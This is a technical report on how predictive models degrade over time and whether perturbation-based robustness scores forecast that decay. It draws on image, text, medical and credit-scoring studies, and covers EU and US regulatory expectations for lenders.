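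The measured decay on abstracts is probably too low. All the models trained for the text tasks use word representations from RoBERTa, a language model released in 2019. A model whose training data supposedly end in 2000 therefore already contains information about later vocabulary that a real model from 2000 would lack. Anyone who tests a pretrained model on dated data needs to check when its pretraining data end.

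Holzinger and Colletti state several other limits. They used three to five random seeds per model and ran no formal significance tests, so small differences in rank mean little. The text tasks cover few categories and use only samples of the full collections. The kinds of model also differ in size, which clearly matters, since the smallest simple network lost 7.1 points and the medium one 12.7. The study doesn't identify which visual or verbal cues changed.

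### Predicting suicide attempts from older records

Xiong and colleagues measured how models that predict whether a mental health patient will attempt suicide within a year age. They used the records of 412,943 patients at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, and trained models for each year from 2010 to 2020. During that period, the hospitals switched to a new system of diagnosis codes and the pandemic began.

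Their method, ADAPT, is meant to slow aging. It fits a separate model to each year and forms mixtures of the past and current models. It treats the mixtures that still fit recent patients as plausible futures, then chooses the model that does best in the worst of them. They compared ADAPT with a model trained on all years pooled, a model trained on only the newest year, and two existing methods, TransGLM and maximin. TransGLM borrows from earlier years that resemble the newest one, and maximin guards against the worst case across all past years.

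| Method | Average AUC, same year | Aging effect at 2 years | Aging effect at 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 0.815 | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| All years pooled | 0.800 | 5.1% | 12.1% |
| TransGLM | 0.794 | 6.5% | 18.0% |
| Newest year only | 0.763 | – | Over 17% |
| Maximin | 0.730 | 3.5% | 5.2% |

Aging figures are hard to interpret without the fresh model's performance. Maximin aged least over eight years, but in its worst test year a fresh maximin model had an AUC of only 0.721, compared with 0.833 for a fresh ADAPT model. Applying the eight-year losses to these figures gives 0.71 for maximin and 0.81 for ADAPT, so an eight-year-old ADAPT model would still rank patients better than a fresh maximin model.

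The results also show why models should be compared on the same year. ADAPT models had an average AUC of 0.815 in their own year, but those trained before 2020 averaged 0.881 on patients from 2020. The other four methods showed the same pattern. 2020 was an easy year to predict, so comparing each model with its own starting performance would wrongly suggest that models improve with age.

ADAPT's advantage also held at a second hospital system, Duke, where its two-year loss was again 2.6%. The eight-year figures are less certain because only three pairs of training years between 2010 and 2020 are eight years apart. ADAPT relies on the future resembling some mixture of the past, and Xiong and colleagues say that unprecedented events would need additional strategies.

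### Ranking and calibration can age separately

The suicide study measured only AUC, which misses cases like label shift, where the predictions stay in the right order but the probabilities become wrong. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of how medical models degrade, describes a nine-year study of seven models for acute kidney injury. The models continued to rank patients well, but their calibration, the match between predicted and actual rates, got worse. A lender that sets interest rates from predicted probabilities would therefore need one drift matrix for AUC and another for calibration error.

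Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, ran such a test with 1.35 million loans from 2007 to 2018. They trained one model on loans issued before 2010 and tested it on each year from 2010 to 2018, recording AUC and calibration error separately. For comparison, they retrained another model every year on the previous three years of loans. This is a good template for lenders, although they would have to retrain on somewhat older loans because outcomes take time to observe.

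Rahman and Tabassum summarize each model by its volatility, the average yearly change in AUC plus the average yearly change in calibration error, ignoring signs. This isn't a measure of decay. A model that is equally bad every year has a volatility of zero, and one that improves is penalized. (They also define a version that counts only the years in which reliability falls.)

### Supporting a claim of no decay

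A lender may want to claim that its model has not decayed. It isn't enough that the fall in performance is statistically insignificant, because a small test set makes almost any fall insignificant. The lender needs a non-inferiority test, which asks whether the data rule out a fall larger than some tolerable amount. It fixes this margin *m* before looking at the later data, leaves the model unchanged, and estimates the change in performance *d* with its standard error SE. The claim holds if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is above the margin:

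$$d-1.96\,\text{SE}>-m$$

Suppose a lender tolerates a fall in AUC of up to 0.02. Its model has an AUC near 0.75, its default rate is 3.6%, and it has 10,000 test loans a year. The standard error of the difference in AUC between two years is then about 0.021. If the AUC falls by 0.005, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about −0.047 to 0.037. The fall isn't significant, but the true fall could be more than twice what the lender tolerates, so the lender can't claim that the model has held up.

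The large lender has 300,000 test loans a year, which reduces the standard error to 0.004. Its AUC falls by 0.010, with an interval from about −0.018 to −0.002. The model has almost certainly got worse, but by less than the margin, so the claim of non-inferiority holds. The small lender would need about 44,000 loans a year to pass the same test, even if its measured AUC didn't change.

In *RegimeFormer*, Ma, Chai and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on a model that predicts how mutations affect proteins. They froze the model and its calibration, fixed a margin of 0.05 in advance, and tested the model on laboratory experiments released after the cutoff. The average rank correlation between predictions and measurements fell from 0.591 to 0.585, a change of −0.006 with an interval from −0.020 to 0.007. The result passed, and would have passed with a margin half as wide. Ma and colleagues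 limit their claim to the average, because results for individual experiments went up or down.

But the test compares old experiments with new ones, so it could have missed some aging if the new experiments were easier to predict. A lender can avoid this problem by retraining on recent loans and testing whether the old model is non-inferior to the new one on the same borrowers. This comparison usually has a smaller standard error too, because an unusual batch of borrowers tends to affect both models alike. If defaults cluster in particular months, the lender should calculate the standard error by resampling whole months, since resampling individual loans would make the confidence interval too narrow.

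The margin should depend on how much harm a worse model would do. For example, a lender could work out how many more of its loans would default at each lower AUC and decide how many it can afford. The time between the training and test data must also match how long the model is meant to be used. A model that passes after six months may still fail in its second year. Some of Vela and colleagues' models performed well for a long time before failing.

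## Whether perturbation scores predict later performance

A literature search in late 2026 found no study that tests the proxy directly on tabular data, such as a lender's. The closest evidence comes from image classifiers, which researchers have tested on both artificially damaged photographs and naturally different ones. Models that withstand the damage often do better on the naturally different photographs too, but much of that link can disappear after controlling for the models' initial accuracy.

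### Effective robustness

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of two classifiers. The first is 80% accurate on ordinary test images and 75% on shifted ones. The second is 90% accurate on ordinary images and 76% on shifted ones. The second model ranks higher on shifted accuracy, but the first ranks higher on how little accuracy it loses, with a drop of 5 points instead of 14.

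It is unfair to compare models either by their accuracy on shifted data or by how much accuracy they lose. The first measure favors models that were more accurate to begin with, and the second can favor a model whose accuracy was already low, like the smallest network in the yearbook portrait study.

Taori and colleagues instead ask whether a model does better under shift than its ordinary accuracy would lead one to expect. They take standard models, meaning those trained without any technique for improving robustness, and fit a line β that predicts shifted accuracy from ordinary accuracy. (They fit it on a logit scale, which gives more weight to gains near 100%.) The effective robustness of a model *f* is its distance above or below that line:

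$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big)$$

If standard models with 80% ordinary accuracy usually get 68% on the shifted images, a classifier with 80% ordinary accuracy that gets 75% on them has an effective robustness of +7 points. If standard models with 90% ordinary accuracy usually get 81%, a classifier with 90% that gets 76% has an effective robustness of −5 points.

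A model with positive effective robustness may still not be worth using. Taori and colleagues looked at variants of the ResNet-50 network trained to resist adversarial attacks. On one set of video frames, these variants had an average effective robustness of 4.3 points, but their accuracy was 8.5 points lower than the original network's. *TabFSBench* (2025), a benchmark for changes in the available input features, found a similar trade-off in some tabular models, which owed their robustness to weaker performance on ordinary data.

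Ordinary accuracy can also create a correlation where the proxy has no value. Suppose that, across many models, ordinary accuracy has a correlation of 0.90 with accuracy on damaged images and 0.95 with accuracy on later images. Damaged and later accuracy will then have a correlation of about 0.86 even if robustness to damage carries no extra information, because good models do well on everything. A partial correlation removes this effect:

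$$r_{SL\cdot A}=\frac{r_{SL}-r_{SA}\,r_{LA}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{SA}^2)(1-r_{LA}^2)}}$$

Here *S* is the result on damaged images, *L* is the later result, and *A* is ordinary accuracy. With these numbers, the correlation falls from 0.86 to about 0.04.

### The 2020 comparison

Taori and colleagues applied this idea to 204 classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, under 213 test conditions. The classifiers included 78 standard models and 86 that used a technique meant to improve robustness. The artificial conditions included adversarial attacks and 38 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and simulated fog. The natural conditions used unmodified photographs from other sources, such as ImageNetV2, a new test set collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure.

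For standard models, ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. The remaining question was whether the other models' robustness to artificial changes predicted how far they lay above or below the line. These were the correlations:

| Natural test | Robustness to corruptions | Robustness to adversarial attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet (objects in varied scenes) | −0.01 | −0.26 |
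| Video frames, first set | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| Video frames, second set | 0.52 | 0.36 |

If both quantities are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.24 means that whichever of two models is more robust to corruption also has the higher effective robustness about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

A ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, two techniques for varying training images, averaged 58.3% accuracy on corrupted images, compared with 41.6% for an ordinary ResNet-50. But on ImageNetV2, its effective robustness, meaning its accuracy beyond what its original ImageNet accuracy predicts, was only 0.7 points higher. Sampling noise may partly explain why the correlation is weak. Most models were within about a point of their predicted accuracy, and with 10,000 test photographs the standard error of an accuracy is about half a point.

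Adversarial robustness did predict performance well on one natural test, which took each model's worst result among nearly identical video frames. The correlations were 0.84 and 0.70. This test is similar to an adversarial attack, since both look for a tiny change that alters the prediction.

Correlations with ImageNetV2 results varied widely between individual corruptions, from −0.06 for one kind of noise to 0.56 for brightness. The brightness figure came from published image files, which carry extra compression. It fell to 0.34 when the testers changed the brightness in memory instead. For ObjectNet, the same change lowered the brightness correlation from 0.48 to 0.11.

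Brightness scores had some predictive value, but a ResNet-50 trained on images with altered brightness had an effective robustness of −0.28 points on ImageNetV2. The training didn't give the model the robustness that its brightness score seemed to indicate. A lender that tunes its models to pass a noise test could run into the same problem.

### Better sets of corruptions

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, replied that the problem was the choice of corruptions. They checked, for 40 corruptions, whether training a model on one made it robust to another, and used the results to sort the corruptions into six categories, such as blurs, lighting changes and color distortions. Across 21 models, robustness to two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 if they came from the same category and 0.10 if they came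 from different ones. A test that draws mainly on one category therefore measures much the same thing repeatedly.

They then generated thousands of corruption sets and compared the fall in accuracy on each with the fall on five natural datasets:

| Corruption set | Average correlation, five natural datasets | Correlation, ImageNetV2 only |
|---|---|---|
| Three from each of two categories | 0.668 | 0.691 |
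| One from each of six categories | 0.716 | 0.751 |
| Three from each of six categories | 0.748 | 0.785 |
| ImageNet-C, an existing benchmark | 0.702 | 0.857 |
| ImageNet-P, an existing benchmark | 0.650 | 0.920 |

The first two sets both contain six corruptions, so the second does better because its corruptions are more varied. Balance between categories also helped. Among sets of 12 corruptions that covered all six categories, the average correlation fell from 0.740 to 0.680 as the categories became less evenly represented. For a lender, this is an argument against adding noise to twelve monthly bills and one income variable, since the result would mostly measure sensitivity to bills.

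The gain over ImageNet-C is small relative to the uncertainty in a study of 21 models. Even if the models were independent, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.748 would run from about 0.47 to 0.89. They are not independent, because they come largely in pairs, one trained with a robustness technique and one without.

A more serious problem is that Laugros and colleagues use the fall in accuracy without adjusting for ordinary accuracy. They say that the models' ordinary accuracies were comparable, but their set includes an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and one trained with AugMix. In Taori and colleagues' list, networks like these are 62% and 78% accurate on ordinary images. Differences that large can affect the fall on both artificial and natural images. ImageNet-C has a correlation of 0.857 with ImageNetV2 in Laugros and colleagues' study, whereas a similar average over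 corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 in the 2020 study. The two studies used different models, but the 2020 study's adjustment for ordinary accuracy probably explains much of the gap. The reply gives good evidence that varied perturbations are better than repetitive ones, but it doesn't overturn the earlier result.

### Blur, snow and fog

The proxy looks stronger when the artificial change imitates a specific real change. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) describes a test on 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr. Every type of technique that helped on artificial corruptions, including larger models and more varied training images, also helped on the real blur. This result is encouraging, but it shows only the direction of the effect, and larger models tend to be more accurate on sharp photographs too.

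The same paper includes a rare test across years. It trained classifiers on Google StreetView photographs of storefronts from 2019 and tested them on photographs from other years. An ordinary ResNet-50 had an error rate of 27.2% on 2019 images and 28.3% on 2018 images. With DeepAugment, the rates were 30.5% and 31.3%. The increases of 1.1 and 0.8 points are too similar to distinguish with 10,000 test images per year. The test also ran backward in time, and the year made so little difference that there was little for any robustness score to predict. Testing on photographs from France, by contrast, roughly doubled the error rate for every network.

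More recent evidence comes from street scenes. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested models that assign every pixel to a class such as road or car. All the models had learned from images taken in ordinary weather. The table gives the correlations between their performance on artificially altered images and on real photographs taken in bad conditions:

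| Artificial change | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | All bad conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Visual resemblance to real conditions was a poor guide to how well a corruption predicted performance. Artificial snow gave the best forecast, even though it looks different from real snow. A semi-transparent picture of frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. The brightness corruption was only weakly related to performance at night, which is less surprising because it makes images lighter.

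These figures don't adjust for performance on clear images, so general model quality probably accounts for part of the 0.759. The correlations for brightness and fog are positive but weak, and a correlation of 0.270 accounts for only 7% of the variation between models. That is too little to justify preferring artificial images to collecting real ones, though *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), which reports a related analysis, treats even these correlations as a reason to do so.

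### Stability on the new data

Scores computed without the true labels can also track accuracy on unfamiliar data. Ng, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness*, evaluated more than 3,000 image and text models. They made ten altered copies of each test record and calculated the share of copies that received the most common prediction. This score had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.75 with accuracy on images from outside the training domain. Ignoring ties, the model with the higher score was therefore also more accurate in about seven of every eight pairs.

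The result depended heavily on the perturbation. The correlation of 0.75 came from a varied mixture of image changes, while erasing random patches gave 0.21 and flipping or cropping gave 0.20. In one text experiment, the correlation rose as the perturbations got stronger, then fell. On medical notes, which were very different from the training data, the best correlation was 0.25 for convolutional networks and 0.54 for the pretrained language model RoBERTa.

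This is some of the strongest evidence for stability scores, but it doesn't show whether the lender can predict at the training cutoff how much accuracy a model will lose. Ng and colleagues calculated the score on the shifted data, which the lender doesn't have at that point. They also compared the score with accuracy rather than with the loss of accuracy. The correlation was 0.79 on images from the training domain, so the score may identify models that are good in general rather than models that last. In most of the text experiments, they deliberately mislabeled some of the training data for some models, which widened the range of quality and made good models easier to tell from bad ones.

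*On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization* (2022) tested a single classifier on many corrupted test sets and found correlations above 0.93 between its stability and accuracy. A lender might use such a score to spot trouble with its model once new applications arrive, before anyone defaults. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes this kind of stability as a promising direction for work beyond the training data.

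### When the labels change their meaning

The image tests leave the correct label unchanged, since a photo of a dog still shows a dog after fog is added. Concept drift changes the correct label for the same input, and perturbing the inputs can't reveal it. *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) studied a case in which the relation between features and labels appeared to change. Weak supervision means training on labels inferred from indirect evidence, as when a lender uses missed payments as a stand-in for default.

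The data came from gene-silencing experiments on human cells. The models had to predict a response score for each of about 252,000 RNA transcripts, the molecules that cells copy from their genes. Their inputs described how abundant each transcript was. The score was the same in every test and came from the change between day 2 and day 7 in one cell line, here called A. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores:

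| Training data | Test data | Ridge regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line A, day 2 | Held-out transcripts, line A, day 2 | 0.442 | 0.383 |
| Line B, day 2 | Line A, day 2 | 0.399 | 0.364 |
| Line A, day 2 | Line A, day 7 | 0.008 | 0.139 |

Boosted trees scored only 0.056 in the last test, where all three models did worse than a constant prediction of the average. The correlation between abundance and the response score was −0.47 on day 2 and almost exactly zero on day 7. The first and last rows use essentially the same training data, so a perturbation score calculated on day 2 would have been much the same whether the model later succeeded or failed.

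However, the way the label was built may have caused part of the collapse. If measurements of abundance contain random error, an overestimate on day 2 lowers the difference between day 7 and day 2, while an overestimate on day 7 raises it. Abundance would then tend to correlate negatively with the label on day 2 and less negatively, or even positively, on day 7, even if the cells had not changed.

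A stricter check also weakens the contrast between cell lines and time. Shoeibi and colleagues recalculated the labels so that no transcript contributed to its own label. Ridge regression's rank correlation was then 0.205 on held-out day 2 data, −0.205 across cell lines and 0.064 over time. They describe the overall pattern as unchanged, but transfer to the other cell line now failed too. The study is still a good example of held-out performance that didn't carry over, but it is much weaker evidence that predicting across time is harder than predicting for a new cell line.

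Shoeibi and colleagues suggest checking whether each feature's correlation with the label has been stable across past contexts. Larger changes in these correlations were associated with worse predictions (correlations of −0.24 for ridge regression and −0.48 for the random forest), but the study had only six pairs of contexts. A lender could try the same check on successive years of old loans. Unlike a noise test, this check directly measures the relation between features and label, which is what concept drift changes.

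### The gap in the tabular evidence

Testing whether perturbation scores predict later performance requires both the scores and a measure of how much performance declines on later data. Existing tabular studies supply these separately. Prakash and colleagues and the SAFE papers, including those by Sokolov and colleagues and by Atif and Giudici, cover the perturbation scores, but the search found nothing in this work that compares the scores with the decline on later data.

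Other studies measure how much performance drops under shift but don't relate the drop to an earlier perturbation score. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) reports that simple neural networks hold up relatively well over time, while models that look up similar past records degrade markedly. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) took models pretrained on many tables and tested them on data about home-equity credit, childhood lead exposure and voting. Every model performed worse on the shifted data in all three tasks. The paper classifies the credit case as label shift, but pure label shift leaves AUC unchanged, so something else must have changed as well.

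In November 2026, *Rethinking GA2Ms* noted that most research on shifted data still focused on images and text. It cited TableShift, a benchmark of 15 tabular tasks, as an exception.

### A test that would decide the matter

Anyone with several years of dated records could test the proxy directly:

1. Choose a cutoff date, and fix the perturbation, its budget and the score before looking at later data.
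2. Train many models on records whose outcomes were known by the cutoff, varying the algorithm, its settings and the inputs.
3. Use held-out records from before the cutoff to measure each model's ordinary performance and its perturbation score.
4. Leave the models unchanged and test them all on the same later records, for example after 12 and 24 months.
5. Calculate the rank correlation between the perturbation score and later performance, adjusted for ordinary performance.

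The last step can use the partial correlation formula above, with ranks in place of the original values. Decay is ordinary performance minus later performance, so once the analysis holds ordinary performance fixed, decay and later performance differ only in sign. (This is exact for ordinary linear correlations and approximate for ranks.)

Adjusting for ordinary performance can reverse the sign of the correlation between robustness and later performance. Suppose robustness has a correlation of −0.5 with ordinary performance and −0.2 with later performance, and ordinary performance has a correlation of 0.8 with later performance. Robustness looks slightly harmful before the adjustment, but the adjusted correlation is +0.38, so among models with equal ordinary performance, the more robust ones tend to do better later.

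For an 80% chance of detecting a true adjusted correlation *r* at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent models needed is roughly

$$n\approx\left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{\operatorname{artanh}(r)}\right)^2+4$$

| True adjusted correlation | Independent models needed | Chance that the more robust of two equally accurate models does better later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 15 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 30 | 67% |
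| 0.3 | 86 | 60% |
| 0.24 | 135 | 58% |

Noise in the later results increases the number of models the test needs. If half the variance between models in adjusted later performance is sampling error, a true correlation of 0.5 appears as 0.35, and the test needs about 60 models instead of 30.

Models trained on the same data are not independent. For example, 100 models might come from ten families, with ten variants in each. If two variants from the same family typically have a correlation of 0.7 in both their robustness scores and their later results, the 100 models provide about as much information as 18 independent ones. Training the same network with more random seeds would add little information.

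Even with thousands of varied models, testing them on a single later period shows only how they handle one shift. If a pandemic made income data unreliable, the test would mainly show which models relied least on income, and different models might do best after the next shift. The test therefore needs several cutoffs and preferably several lenders. Suppose the adjusted correlations from ten unrelated lenders averaged 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The 95% interval for the average would run from about 0.09 to 0.51, which would be reasonable evidence that the proxy works across different shifts.

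Choosing the perturbation in advance matters because trying many will usually turn up one that seems to predict later performance. With 30 models and 40 unrelated perturbation scores, the best score would have a correlation of about 0.4 with later performance by chance alone.

Much of what a test would need already exists. Ng and colleagues systematically varied network depth, width and training settings to create a large pool of models. Holzinger and Colletti stored the models behind their drift matrices. Computing perturbation scores for those stored models would be an easy first test on images and text, although their 21 portrait models, many of them different sizes of the same design, are too few to establish whether the scores predict later performance.

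The perturbation score should also be compared with a simpler predictor, which is how quickly the performance of similar models trained at an earlier cutoff declined. If a lender's 2021 boosted trees declined faster than its 2021 logistic regression, the same may well be true of the 2023 versions. A perturbation test is worth adding only if it improves on that forecast.

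## Setting a pass mark, reporting the score and retesting after deployment

A lender that has measured its model's robustness still has to decide whether the score is good enough. No study has yet linked perturbation scores to later decay in model performance on tabular data, so for now the lender has to base the pass mark on a comparison with a simpler model or on the cost of the errors that the perturbation imitates.

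### Where a pass mark can come from

ArPPV has no absolute scale, so the lender needs a baseline, such as a logistic regression with the same inputs. The lender applies the same perturbation to both models and divides the model's score by the baseline's. In the credit card test by Prakash and colleagues, the boosted trees' ArPPV was 1.23 times the logistic regression's under raw correlated noise and 1.35 times under adaptive correlated noise. A lender with a limit of 1.3 would have accepted the trees under raw noise but rejected them under adaptive noise.

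The ratio also penalizes models that separate applicants more sharply. Suppose the trees have an ArPPV of 0.012 and their predictions have a standard deviation of 0.06, and the baseline's figures are 0.010 and 0.04. The trees' predictions move 20% farther than the baseline's but less relative to their spread (0.20 against 0.25), so it makes sense to report both comparisons. The baseline must also be a model the lender would be willing to use, not one that gives everyone the same probability.

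On a scale from 0 to 1, a pass mark that sounds strict may be lenient. If the original and perturbed predictions are normally distributed with the same mean and spread, an RGR of 0.90 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.80 between them. The predictions then typically move by 63% of their standard deviation, and by 20% even at an RGR of 0.99. Sokolov and colleagues leave the threshold to the operator's risk appetite, and the marks in their worked example, 0.75 and 0.80, are only illustrations.

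When the perturbation imitates a real error, costs are a firmer basis for the pass mark. Suppose mistakes in stated incomes flip some of a lender's 100,000 decisions a year, and each flip costs it an average of 150 euros in lost business or extra defaults. Checking every income against payroll records would prevent these flips and cost 90,000 euros a year, the same as 600 flips. The lender should therefore tolerate a flip rate of up to 0.6% and pay for the checks if the rate is higher. This pass mark applies only to today's input errors and can't be used to judge how long the model will last.

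### One score for three properties

The SAFE compliance score combines accuracy, explainability and robustness. The tester measures each one at *L* levels of severity, which gives three curves. The accuracy values *aᵢ* fall as the tester subtracts the contributions of successive groups of records, the explainability values *eⱼ* come from removing more and more inputs, and the robustness values *rₖ* come from stronger and stronger perturbations. The score is an average over all *L*³ combinations of the three:

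$$\text{score}=\operatorname{mean}_{i,j,k}\; m(a_i,e_j,r_k)$$

Here *m* is some kind of mean. If it is the arithmetic mean, the score is the average of the three curves' averages. Even a model that ranks every case correctly scores below 1 overall, because its accuracy curve falls by construction.

Averaging can hide a serious weakness. Take an invented model with an accuracy of 0.9, an explainability of 0.9 and a robustness of 0.3, each measured at a single level. The table shows its score under four rules, along with the scores that Sokolov and colleagues found for two models of German credit data, with 95% intervals:

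| Rule | Invented model | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root mean square | 0.75 | 0.699 (0.678–0.725) | 0.721 (0.701–0.746) |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.70 | 0.631 (0.603–0.661) | 0.672 (0.646–0.700) |
| Geometric mean | 0.62 | 0.535 (0.492–0.567) | 0.601 (0.567–0.632) |
| Minimum | 0.30 | – | – |

The arithmetic mean is 0.70 both for the invented model, whose scores are uneven, and for a model that scores 0.70 on all three properties. The root mean square is higher for the invented model. The geometric mean is somewhat lower for it, but only the minimum makes its poor robustness obvious.

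Sokolov and colleagues pass a model if its whole interval lies above the pass mark and fail it if the whole interval lies below. If the interval crosses the mark, the result is undecided. With a mark of 0.65, both credit models pass under the root mean square, fail under the geometric mean and are undecided under the arithmetic mean, so a tester could get any of the three results by choosing which mean to use.

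A lender can avoid this by setting a separate pass mark for each property and requiring the model to meet all of them. It can still publish the combined score, but high accuracy then can't make up for robustness the lender considers too low.

### What the intervals cover

Sokolov and colleagues calculated the intervals with a paired bootstrap, drawing 2,000 samples from the 300 test records and recalculating all three properties on each. Using the same sample for all three matters because an unusual batch of borrowers can affect several scores at once. If the scores tend to rise and fall together, treating them as independent makes the interval for their average too narrow.

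The size of the error follows from a short formula. Let *R* be the width of the correct interval divided by the width under independence. If the *p* properties contribute equally to the uncertainty and have an average correlation of ρ̄, then

$$R^2=1+(p-1)\,\bar\rho$$

With three properties and an average correlation of 0.3, *R* is √1.6 ≈ 1.26, so an interval that assumes independence is about 21% too narrow. If the correlations are negative, the interval is too wide.

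Sokolov and colleagues checked the method in simulations where they knew the true score. Their nominal 95% intervals contained it in 94% to 97% of trials, depending on the scenario. Intervals that assumed independence contained it in 80% to 99.8% of trials. In the German credit data, assuming independence changed the interval widths by about 3% at most.

Assuming independence mattered more when they multiplied the scores of two models tested on the same 300 records, to represent a chain of two automated decisions. The combined score was 0.827, with an interval from 0.787 to 0.867. Assuming independence narrowed the interval to 0.796 to 0.857. With a pass mark of 0.79, the narrower interval would have produced a pass that the data don't support.

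More test records can settle an undecided result. If the estimate stayed the same, the random forest's arithmetic score of 0.672 would clear a mark of 0.65 with about 420 records instead of 300. But these intervals cover only sampling error, which is how much the score might vary among other borrowers from the same population. Adding test records from that population would not show how the score might change for next year's borrowers.

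Sokolov and colleagues propose a signed certificate that records the score, its interval, the test settings and a date by which someone must recalibrate, which is 90 days after issue in their example. The interval calculation doesn't determine that date. A lender that waits two years for loan outcomes could update the robustness score after 90 days, but couldn't yet measure the accuracy of its 24-month predictions on new loans.

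### What European law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 15 Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*. Out-of-time tests come closer to measuring this consistency than a single perturbation test does. The article sets no numerical level, but it requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

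The requirement does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed it from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include assessing people's creditworthiness. For AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, the new date is 2 August 2028. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the change took effect on 27 July 2026.

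Systems already on the market before the relevant date come under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly, though systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private lender could therefore keep an old credit model outside these rules by leaving it unchanged, but models left unchanged become outdated. Retraining could end the exemption if it counts as a significant design change, so lenders have some reason to put it off.

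The delay is partly due to missing technical standards. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists accuracy and robustness among the subjects for which the Commission requested standards. Once the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to a harmonised standard, systems that follow it are legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). By October 2026, only the standard on quality management had appeared.

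Standards for robustness seem to be some way behind. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July 2026 list of major standards, includes draft parts of a trustworthiness standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, but none on accuracy or robustness. According to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* page, a project for a fourth part, on accuracy, began on 4 August 2026. A lender can already use ISO/IEC 24029, an international series on the robustness of neural networks, but it doesn't carry the legal presumption.

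The Act also requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale. The Omnibus dropped a planned binding template and instead requires the Commission to publish guidance, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

### What US bank regulators expect

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US agencies replaced their 2011 guidance with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It mentions out-of-time testing as one way to test a model during development. Once the model is in use, the bank compares the model's outputs with real outcomes and monitors whether changes in products, clients or markets have affected it. If the results fall outside the bank's own thresholds, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model.

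The guidance is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it. Regulators can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or violations of law. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the other agencies, also withdrew 1997 guidance on credit scoring models and announced a forthcoming request for information on how banks use AI. For now, the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI.

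In both jurisdictions, then, the lender has to choose its own thresholds and be able to defend them.

### Watching the inputs with the PSI

After deployment, the inputs arrive before any other new data. The population stability index (PSI), used earlier to find unstable records, can also compare new applicants with those in the training data. It is again the sum of (*q* − *p*) × ln(*q*/*p*) over the bins, but *p* is now a bin's share of the training records and *q* is its share of the new ones.

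Suppose 30% of past applicants earned under 25,000 euros, 45% earned between 25,000 and 40,000, and 25% earned more. This quarter the shares are 22%, 45% and 33%. The lowest bin contributes (−0.08) × ln(0.22/0.30) ≈ 0.025 and the highest contributes 0.08 × ln(0.33/0.25) ≈ 0.022. The middle bin contributes nothing because its share hasn't changed, so the PSI is 0.047.

By a common convention, PSI values under 0.1 need no action and values over 0.25 indicate a large shift. The same limits apply however many applicants there are. If nothing has changed and the training sample is very large, the PSI averages about (*B* − 1)/*n* for *B* bins and *n* new applicants. With ten bins and 100 applicants a month, it will exceed 0.1 by chance in about a third of months. With 20,000 applicants, it will rarely exceed 0.001 by chance, so a value of 0.05 reflects a real change even though it is below the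 0.1 limit.

The PSI is also a poor measure of how much a shift harms predictions. It is 0.42 when the high-debt share rises from 20% to 50%, even though the example model's predictions stay correct, and it is zero when only the default rates change.

The reference data should stay fixed. If the high-debt share rises by one percentage point a month for 30 months, the PSI between successive months never exceeds 0.001, so only a comparison with the training data reveals the shift.

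Testing every input separately also produces false alarms. With 20 inputs and a 5% significance level, the lender should expect one false alarm a month. In *McUDI*, Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues (2024) tested only the inputs with above-average importance to the model, using random forests that predict failures of computing jobs and hard disks. Retraining only after an alarm gave similar performance to retraining on a fixed schedule, and experts had to label about 30,000 fewer job records and 260,000 fewer disk records.

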